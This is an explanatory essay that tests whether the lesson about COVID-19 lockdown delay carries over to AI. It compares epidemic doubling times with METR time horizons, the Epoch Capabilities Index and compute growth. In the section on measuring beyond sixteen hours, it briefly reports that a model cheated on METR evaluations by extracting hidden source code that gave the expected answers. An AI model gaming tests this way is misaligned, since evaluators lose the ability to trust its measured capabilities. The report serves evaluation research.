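# Does the COVID-19 lesson about delay apply to AI? Epidemic growth and AI capability growth compared

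## What did early COVID-19 show about the cost of delay, and how is that applied to AI?

COVID-19 spread across most of the world in the first months of 2020, and many governments that had held back in February and early March were ordering people to stay at home by the end of March. Infections had been multiplying, so a decision made a week late had to deal with a much larger epidemic. Some writers have since argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is at a similar point. They say that AI systems are improving quickly, that most people underestimate how quickly, and that delaying a response will do harm much as it did in 2020. Judging this argument requires a careful look at what happened in 2020, because early action was so valuable then for fairly specific reasons.

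### How infections multiply

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The word doesn't mean "fast": money in a savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially too. The handiest measure of speed is the doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double. If I₀ people have the infection today and the doubling time is d days, then after t days the number is

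I(t) = I₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose 1,000 people have the virus and infections double every three days. A week holds 7/3 doublings, and 2^(7/3) is about 5, so a government that waits a week faces about 5,000 infections. If it waits two weeks, infections grow by a factor of 2^(14/3), or about 25, to 25,000. The growth factor doesn't depend on the starting number. A week's delay turns 10 infections into 50 and 100,000 into 500,000, which is why delay looks harmless early on, when it adds 40 infections, and ruinous later, when it adds 400,000.

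England's epidemic grew within this range, or perhaps a little more slowly. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London whose modelling helped shape the government's strategy, said in The Independent's *Coronavirus* that infections had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown. In a 2023 witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one of the modellers who advised the government put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that rate, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 each week.

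Epidemiologists also describe the growth person by person. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Above 1 an outbreak grows, and below 1 it shrinks. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model of transmission to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys from the seven health-service regions of England. They estimated R at 2.8 in a population with no immunity, and at 0.68 in mid-April 2020, halfway through the first lockdown. At 2.8, a hundred infected people infect 280, who infect 784. At 0.68, a hundred infect 68, who infect 46. R alone gives no speed, since one also has to know how long each round of infection takes. (If every round took exactly five and a half days, an R of 2.8 would mean a doubling about every 3.7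 days.)

### A week in March 2020

The best-known official verdict on the delay is Hallett's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025), which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, published on 20 November. It covers how the UK's four governments made their decisions. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the UK government introduced advisory restrictions (self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing) on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as chair of the Inquiry, Baroness Hallett called February 2020 a lost month. She said the evidence suggests that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or approximately 23,000.

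The figure of 23,000 deaths avoided by acting a week earlier is a model estimate. Knock and colleagues fitted a model to the epidemic, then reran it with the interventions at different dates. The model gives 48,600 deaths with the actual dates and 25,600 with every intervention a week earlier. The 95% credible interval for the earlier dates (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) runs from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so acting a week earlier might have avoided anywhere from roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. With a further week's delay, the model gives 132,800 deaths, with an interval from 91,900 to 180,700.

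The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the reduction, and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported the 23,000 figure as fact. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected that this wording overstated how certain the number was. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the modellers moved the advisory restrictions and the mandatory lockdown forward together, so the 23,000 figure does not isolate the effect of the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the summary had been "too definitive" but stood by the overall finding, which he said rested on all the evidence, not one model. The correction matters little for a comparison with AI, because the lesson people draw is about acting a week earlier, whatever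 the mix of measures.

A simpler model makes it easier to see where such numbers come from. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) left out nearly all the biology and estimated three growth factors from England's confirmed cases. New cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day before any measures took effect, by about 1.06 a day under voluntary distancing, and by about 0.96 a day in lockdown. They then simulated the epidemic with these changes moved a week earlier. Total cases by 1 June fell from 158,339 to 40,947, a drop of 74%. With the changes two weeks earlier, the total was 10,494, a drop of 93%. Each week of delay multiplied the total by nearly 4, close to the 3.8-fold increase produced by seven days of growth at 1.21 a day. The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumption that cases grew exponentially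 until the measures took effect. That assumption fits England's data for March 2020 well, but the conclusion doesn't hold where the assumption fails.

The two studies disagree about how many deaths locking down a week earlier would have prevented. Arnold and colleagues estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, a reduction of 74%. They multiplied cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, so deaths necessarily fell by the same percentage as cases. Knock and colleagues modelled age groups and care homes separately and found a reduction of about half. Care homes may explain some of the gap. They accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths, and in the model transmission inside them kept rising after the lockdown had reduced it elsewhere. Even in this textbook case of harmful delay, deaths were not strictly proportional to cases, but they followed cases closely enough for a week to make a very large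 difference.

Arnold and colleagues also estimated how many days of lockdown it would have taken to bring daily cases down to the level England reached on 1 June. The actual lockdown took 69 days, whereas one starting a week earlier would have taken 35. Cases rose by 21% a day before lockdown but fell by only about 4% a day during it, so one week of growth takes around 33 days of lockdown to undo. Another week of delay would multiply infections by nearly 4 and add roughly a month to the lockdown. Because the length of the lockdown grows linearly with delay in this model, the model doesn't support the claim that the cost of intervention "grows exponentially".

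Hallett went further and suggested that if the advisory restrictions had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or, "conceivably", unnecessary. The claim that it would have been shorter looks solid, but neither model gives much support to the idea that England could have avoided it altogether. Under voluntary distancing, cases still grew by 6% a day, doubling every twelve days, and Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently pushed R below 1. Starting the advisory measures earlier would have allowed time to see whether they were working while infections were lower, as Hallett also said, but on these estimates stronger measures would still have been needed.

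Timing mattered much less once infections were falling. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December 2020, while starting it one week earlier would have prevented 23,000. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have had immunity by the autumn, unless the autumn measures also came earlier. The one-week delay led to so many deaths because infections were growing steeply and effective measures were available that nobody had yet used.

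### From the virus to AI

Applying this to AI requires a few terms. In AI, a model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT (epidemiologists use the word differently). Its weights are the numbers it has learned in training, often many billions of them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can download and run the resulting open-weight model. Compute is the computing power developers need to train models, run experiments and operate the finished product. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time and the developers that build them.

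Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. This makes it different from an infection, which has already happened to somebody. A capability may go unused for a long time, or be in use in ten thousand offices within a month.

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared reactions to AI with reactions to early COVID-19 in a blog post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He recalled that in early 2020, politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility, although anybody who extended the curve could see it coming. He thought that commentators on AI were repeating the mistake when they saw today's systems make errors and concluded that AI would never do the work properly. His main evidence was the growth in AI systems' time horizons. A time horizon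 is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons had been doubling regularly, and he extended the trend to predict that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote for a much wider audience in his February 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening". He asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus abroad while nearly everyone else carried on as usual, and told them they were now in the same position with something bigger than COVID-19. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also recalled early 2020 when talking about AI, and the philosopher Will MacAskill has made the comparison too. Others had discussed it earlier. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and her critics were arguing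 about it in 2020, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took it up in a 2024 talk.

Writing that compares AI to early COVID-19 tends to combine the claim that people underestimate exponential growth with the claim that action becomes harder the longer one waits. Schrittwieser argues almost entirely for the first claim and uses it to make a forecast. He doesn't ask anybody to stop anything. Shumer urges his readers to hurry, but in adapting their own lives, by learning to use the tools, building up some savings and being early. A reader could follow all of this advice without believing that governments could or should slow AI progress.

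An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the habit of underrating AI progress "exponential blindness" and compares it to staying on the beach while the sea draws back before a tsunami. Acting earlier would help people on the beach reach high ground but wouldn't make the tsunami smaller, whereas early action against a virus can shrink the outbreak itself. The claim that people underestimate AI progress therefore doesn't establish that each month of inaction makes AI harder to control, and writers who move from the first claim to the second usually give no extra argument for it.

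Cases where people misjudge an exponential and lose nothing by waiting are easy to find. Someone in the 1990s who underestimated how fast disk storage was getting cheaper, and therefore put off buying a drive, paid less for it. Delay can also do harm when nothing is growing exponentially, as with a leaking roof. So although there is a fair amount of evidence that people misread AI trends, we can learn little from it about how much harm delay would do.

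### The argument in five premises

The argument that delay would do as much harm in AI as it did with COVID-19 in 2020 depends on roughly these assumptions.

1. Something that one can count grows exponentially.
2. It grows by itself unless somebody stops it.
3. Harm is proportional to it.
4. Intervention reverses the growth.
5. Each delay raises the price of intervention.

If all of this holds, waiting one doubling time doubles the harm and leaves more work for whoever intervenes.

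Infections in England in March 2020 came close to meeting every condition on the list. They doubled about every four days. The virus needed no funding or deliberate effort to spread, because ordinary social contact was enough to give it an R of 2.8. Epidemic growth eventually levels off, but England was far from that point. Harm was nearly proportional to infections. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 1% of infected people died at the start of the first wave and about 0.8% by the end, as treatment improved and pressure on hospitals eased. Lockdown reduced R to 0.68, so infections fell. Delay lengthened the lockdown needed, by about a month for a one-week delay.

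The premises need separate testing for AI, partly because they don't all weaken the case for early action when they fail. If harm is not proportional to the thing that grows, knowing how fast that thing doubles is little help in estimating the harm from a delay. If intervention cannot reverse the growth, a late start is worse than it was with the virus, because England could recover from its late start by staying in lockdown longer. If the growth depends on a handful of companies continuing to spend money, a government that acts late can regulate those companies, whereas it could not regulate the virus. When a premise fails, early action may still be justified, but the case for it has to rest on something other than the analogy.

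### Eight times as much of what?

The formula itself can also be applied to AI. If AI, in some sense, doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a year's delay makes the consequences 2^(12/4) = 8 times as large. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be about 3.3.

At these rates, a year of AI progress, or about three doublings, would correspond to eleven to thirteen days of the epidemic in England in March 2020. A week's delay then multiplied infections by more than 3, while a week's delay in AI would allow growth of about 4%. This suggests that people who compare AI with early 2020 should worry less about weeks of delay than about the one or two years that a major law can take to pass.

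For the virus, an eightfold increase clearly meant 8 times as many infected people. That one count measured what was growing, what caused further growth, and what a lockdown had to bring back down. It also gave an estimate of deaths, since about one in a hundred infected people died.

With AI, different quantities fill the four roles. If the time horizon is what doubles, a year's delay means that the best systems go from completing one-hour tasks to completing eight-hour tasks. That is a large increase in the difficulty of the work the best model can finish, but it doesn't measure how many copies of that model are running, how many groups have access to it, how many people it has harmed, or how much it would cost a government to restrict it. Each of those has its own units and presumably its own growth rate, if it grows exponentially at all. An eightfold rise in task length could come with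 an eightfold rise in harm, with hardly any rise if people use the longer tasks mostly for bookkeeping, or with a much larger one if the first task that does serious damage takes a skilled person five hours.

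## Does AI capability grow exponentially in the sense that infections did?

An infection count is a count of people, so we can say that one town has twice as many cases as another without a theory of disease. The count has a true zero, when nobody has the virus, and each case adds one to it. Testing in England in March 2020 missed a great many cases, so the published figures were poor, but a definite number of people were infected.

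It is less clear that AI capability has such a number. People who write about the pace of AI mostly rely on one of two measures, the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon has grown exponentially for years. The ECI covers many of the same models but has risen in a nearly straight line, with an upward bend in 2024. At most one of these curves, and possibly neither, shows how capability itself grows.

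### What doubling requires

Statisticians classify scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Marathon finishing positions are ordinal because they show that the second-place runner beat the third, but not whether the gap was a second or ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal steps are also equal amounts. The Celsius scale works like this, since going from 10 to 20 is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. (In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.) A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length, money and counts of infected people are all on ratio scales.

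Types of scale differ in how far their numbers can change without losing information. On a ratio scale, multiplying all the numbers by a constant preserves the information, as in converting metres to feet. On an interval scale, adding a constant also preserves it. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the numbers in the same order preserves it.

The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step. It still doubles if every number is multiplied by 3 (3, 6, 12, 24), but not if 100 is added to each (101, 102, 104, 108). Taking base-2 logarithms keeps the numbers in the same order but gives 0, 1, 2, 3, which increases linearly. So "grows exponentially" has a definite meaning only on a ratio scale. The weaker claim that progress is speeding up needs an interval scale, and the claim that this year's models are better than last year's needs only an order.

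### Time horizons

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times.

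Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and for each system Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β describe the system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the system succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about twelve minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

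They then plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), credited the method with measuring very different tasks in the same unit, human time, and thought the clear trend suggested that the method was measuring something real.

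The exact numbers depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and retested several older models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and is 61 times as long on the new ones, though neither model had changed. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

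### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score almost nothing on it and later ones almost everything. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a formula much like METR's:

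score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α at 1, a model scores 88% if its capability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 27% if it is one unit below. Epoch AI starts with only the scores and searches for the values of C, D and α that together fit them best. Psychologists and examiners use the same family of methods, called item response theory, to compare people who sat different tests.

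The scores don't determine the zero of this scale or the size of its units, so Epoch AI has to choose both, which means it isn't a ratio scale. Epoch AI once put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150. The equal steps also depend on the assumption that σ is the right curve, since σ makes going from 27% to 50% count as one unit and from 50% to 88% as two. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models a little differently. The ECI is therefore an interval scale if we accept σ, but strictly speaking only an ordinal scale otherwise.

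### Six doublings or 24 points

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between the two, the time horizon on METR's current suite rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is nearly six doublings, or one about every five months. Epoch AI's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" reports that the ECI rose 24 points over the same period, from 125.8 to 150, or about 10 points a year. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore corresponded to a rise of about four ECI points on average.

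The two charts look so different because METR converts ability into minutes. Both formulas use the same curve to relate a model's ability to a task's difficulty, and METR's has log h where Epoch AI's has C. Converting log h into minutes turns equal steps in ability into equal multiples of time. If METR charted log h on an ordinary axis, its line would look much like Epoch AI's.

The choice of chart affects how alarming a new model looks. When METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, some commentators thought the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was fairly close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

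The exponential isn't just an artefact of the axis, though. Minutes of human work have a true zero and equal units. METR's curve-fitting doesn't use release dates, so nothing forced the logarithms of the horizons to line up over six years. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on the data up to March 2025, and reports on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the exponential fitted much better. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has therefore grown exponentially, but concluding that capability has too requires assuming that capability is proportional to task length.

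### Is a task twice as long twice the achievement?

Gregory Lewis, working as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis. On his account, people have to infer the tested skill from a test score, and then general capability from that skill. Because these links are loose, scores can show which model is more capable but not by how much. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but few people would say 50% better. A time horizon can therefore be a good ratio scale for task length but give only a ranking of models by capability.

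His most striking example compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, had one of 719 minutes. If capability rises linearly with the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

The same reasoning gives an equally odd result for the virus, but that result is true. With infections doubling every four days, four days in March 2020 added about as many infections as all the weeks before them. We can accept this because each infection was a separate person. AI capability has no comparable unit we could count to show that a single model update added more than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

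Lewis's figure for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that at 5 hours it would barely improve on Opus 4.5. Lewis also grants that on the 80% horizon, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But his argument doesn't depend on this model. Whenever a horizon more than doubles, the latest gain in minutes exceeds all the earlier ones combined, and at METR's rates that happens at least every year or so.

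Someone could also accept the strange conclusion. Employers pay for time, and our intuitions may compress large differences, as our hearing does with loudness. Lewis considers this possibility, and he doesn't claim that the logarithm is the correct measure either.

Lewis suggests a reason why the horizons look exponential. He supposes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, and that a less able person needs some constant multiple of an abler person's time. AI systems that improve by equal steps would then complete tasks that take people exponentially longer, and the exponential would reflect human working time more than AI. Some of METR's own data fit this suggestion. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The staff were surely not 18 times as capable,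 and their familiarity with the code explains much of the gap. The gap also means that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for the sort of person METR hired to do it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how task length relates to difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

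To an AI system, then, a task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder than one that takes two minutes, so a modest gain in ability can raise its time horizon sharply. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised model predicted results not used to fit it more accurately than their version of METR's method did on all twelve measures they tried, though for most individual systems the difference was too small to separate from noise.

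Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability more faithfully than it tracks task length. But ability can't be said to double, because the score's zero and unit are arbitrary. If one trusts the model, equal increases in the score are equal gains in ability, whereas a doubling of task length may be a large or a small gain.

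Some academic papers treat a doubling of time horizons as a doubling of capability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) do so in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and conclude from the seven-month doubling time that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable as they are today". The arithmetic is correct, since six years hold about ten doublings and 2^10 is 1,024, but it shows only that the systems would complete software tasks about a thousand times as long.

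They also expect AI in 2030 to be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. Yet the same article cites a test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-5 scored only about twice as high as GPT-4, 57% against 27%. O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. That caution is sensible, but even if the trend held everywhere, we still wouldn't know what "1000 times as capable" means.

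### What six months of delay would mean

Even if the time horizon is the right thing to measure, the factor by which it grows during a delay depends heavily on which published doubling time one uses.

| Doubling time | Models it rests on | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 4.1 | 17 | 295 |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 12 |

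In March 2020, modellers' estimates of the doubling time in England were close enough to plan with. For AI, a two-year delay could mean growth by a factor of 12 or nearly 300, so a writer can make delay look catastrophic by picking the first row or manageable by picking the last.

Picking the first row assumes that progress sped up in 2024. Both the time horizons and the ECI show a speed-up, but Lewis suspects that the tests caused some of it. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 66 of the 228 tasks take under a minute.

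A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to succeed. If a system's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate on a chain of twenty steps rises from 36% to 67%. Steady progress would then seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which happened at about that time. The ECI also added many new reasoning benchmarks in the same period, just as developers began training models to reason at length. Lewis calls his evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration remains quite possible.

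The tasks in METR's suite may also misrepresent progress on ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or missing information, but improved at a similar rate on messy and less messy tasks. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI published on its internal research tasks, he found that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but a speed-up of AI research would depend on these tasks.

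Measured in ECI points, AI capability advances by about the same amount during a delay of a given length, whenever the delay begins. Epoch AI puts the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so a six-month delay lets the frontier advance by seven or eight points, whether it starts in 2024 or 2026. Delay may still be a mistake, but on this measure the COVID-19 lesson that each week of waiting does more harm than the week before doesn't carry over. It would carry over only if there were a reason to think that harm from AI follows task length in minutes rather than ECI points.

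### Beyond sixteen hours

The time horizon of the newest models is hard to measure. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best systems succeed on too many of them. Even before that, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That is nearly four doublings, or eleven months of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. As Timothy B. Lee put it, we know that the model is better than its predecessors, but it's hard to say how much better.

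Later tests had other problems. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, one of which was a contest to train a small language model quickly. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

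A doubling time quoted in late 2026 therefore probably comes from a trend that leaves out the strongest systems. The trend lines in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding tools and the software business, exclude every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, following METR's rule. Epidemiologists also had late and patchy data in March 2020, but their instruments kept working as the outbreak grew.

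### When an order is enough

A government may only need to know whether a model can do some particular thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, rather than how many times better the model has become. The answer is the same on any of the three scales. A model that passes the eight-hour mark on a certain day passes the logarithm of eight hours on the same day, so a rule that applies once a model can do a given task works equally well whether capability grows exponentially or in a straight line.

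Claims like this are also easier to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. It is fair to call this a doubling because a share of tasks has a true zero, but the share can double only once more before it reaches its limit of 100%.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on human work buy the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives results for six models on one machine-learning task, ranging from $0 to $3,300. That scale also has a true zero, but we can't say how many times better another model is than the models that scored $0, because that would mean dividing by zero.

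Even the ranking of models can be uncertain when they are close in capability. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. Capability thresholds also need to be defined by the task as well as its length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so whether it could do "two-hour tasks" depended on the task.

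Some companies' own safety rules require a measure of capability that does more than rank AI systems. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires overall capability progress to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause.

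"Twice as fast" compares two speeds, so it needs a scale with equal units. If progress is measured in minutes of task length, any steady exponential will soon be twice as fast as it was. At a doubling time of 207 days, the minutes gained each month more than triple every year without any change in the trend. The same trend has a constant speed on the ECI, so progress would become twice as fast on that scale only if the trend changed.

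METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's best guess was that progress on easily measured tasks had become about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, ties the estimate to the slope of the ECI. If so, the estimate depends on the assumption that a point near 165 represents as much progress as a point near 140. That may well be roughly true, but benchmark scores alone aren't enough to establish it.

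If a model becomes dangerous when it crosses a capability threshold, judging the effect of delay requires a forecast of when that will happen, and a trend in time horizons can still help estimate the date. If time horizons double every 89 days, a system goes from eight-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks, a working week, in about seven months. With a doubling time of 207 days, this takes about sixteen months.

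## How do computing power and running copies of AI systems grow?

The quantities in AI that most resemble an infection count are the number of chips, the computing power they supply and the number of copies of AI systems running on them. Computing power has grown exponentially for years. The number of running copies grows less steadily, because a company with enough chips can start a hundred thousand copies in a day.

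### Chips, clusters and training runs

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, also estimates how many AI chips exist, using company accounts, analysts' coverage and press reports. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the surge in AI computing in 2023.

Data on the largest single machines go back further. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019. The data centre that Epoch AI ranked first in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, and the one it ranked first in June 2025 had that of 300,000.

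| Quantity | Source | Period | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputer | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | Epoch AI | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | Epoch AI | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips | Epoch AI | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
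| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Epoch AI | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

A doubling time of nine months is nearly 70 times as long as infections in England took to double in March 2020.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, has grown about twice as fast as the performance of the leading supercomputer. If nothing else changed, a developer would each year have to use the leading supercomputer for twice as long as the year before, or spread the work over several machines.

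The last two rows of the table differ because one describes the stock of chips and the other describes chip sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since, and the stock's growth is still slowing towards that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it was 1 at the start of that year, new chips added 2. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 5, taking the stock from 3 to 8, a factor of 2.7. Another year at the same pace would take it to 20.5, a factor of 2.6, and the yearly factor would keep falling towards 2.5. Total cases and new cases in an epidemic converge on the same growth rate in the same way. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

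The choice of unit matters here too, though less than it did for capability. An H100 equivalent measures arithmetic operations per second. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task step by step with tools such as a web browser, also needs memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. The first rate implies a doubling every five and a half months, and the second about every nine months.

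### How copies come about

A trained model is a file, and copying it to another disk costs almost nothing. A copy on a disk does no work, though. To run, the weights have to sit in the memory of suitable chips, and a frontier model usually needs several expensive ones. So the number of copies at work is roughly

copies = chips assigned to running the model ÷ chips needed per copy

The number of copies already running doesn't appear in this formula. A company that pays to run 1,000 copies for a month still has 1,000 copies at the end, while 1,000 infections that double every four days become about 180,000 in the same month.

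Copies therefore appear in bulk. When a developer releases a model, the number in use can go from a few test copies to as many as the available chips allow. When the developer retires the model, the number on its own servers falls to zero, though other people may keep running an open-weight model. Neither change has a doubling time to measure.

The number of running copies depends partly on what counts as one copy, because one set of weights loaded on a group of chips can serve many users at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory that manufacturers will have shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open-weight models.

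Copies also differ in speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Nobody has built such a system, but if the forecast came true, the number of copies would greatly understate how much work they were doing.

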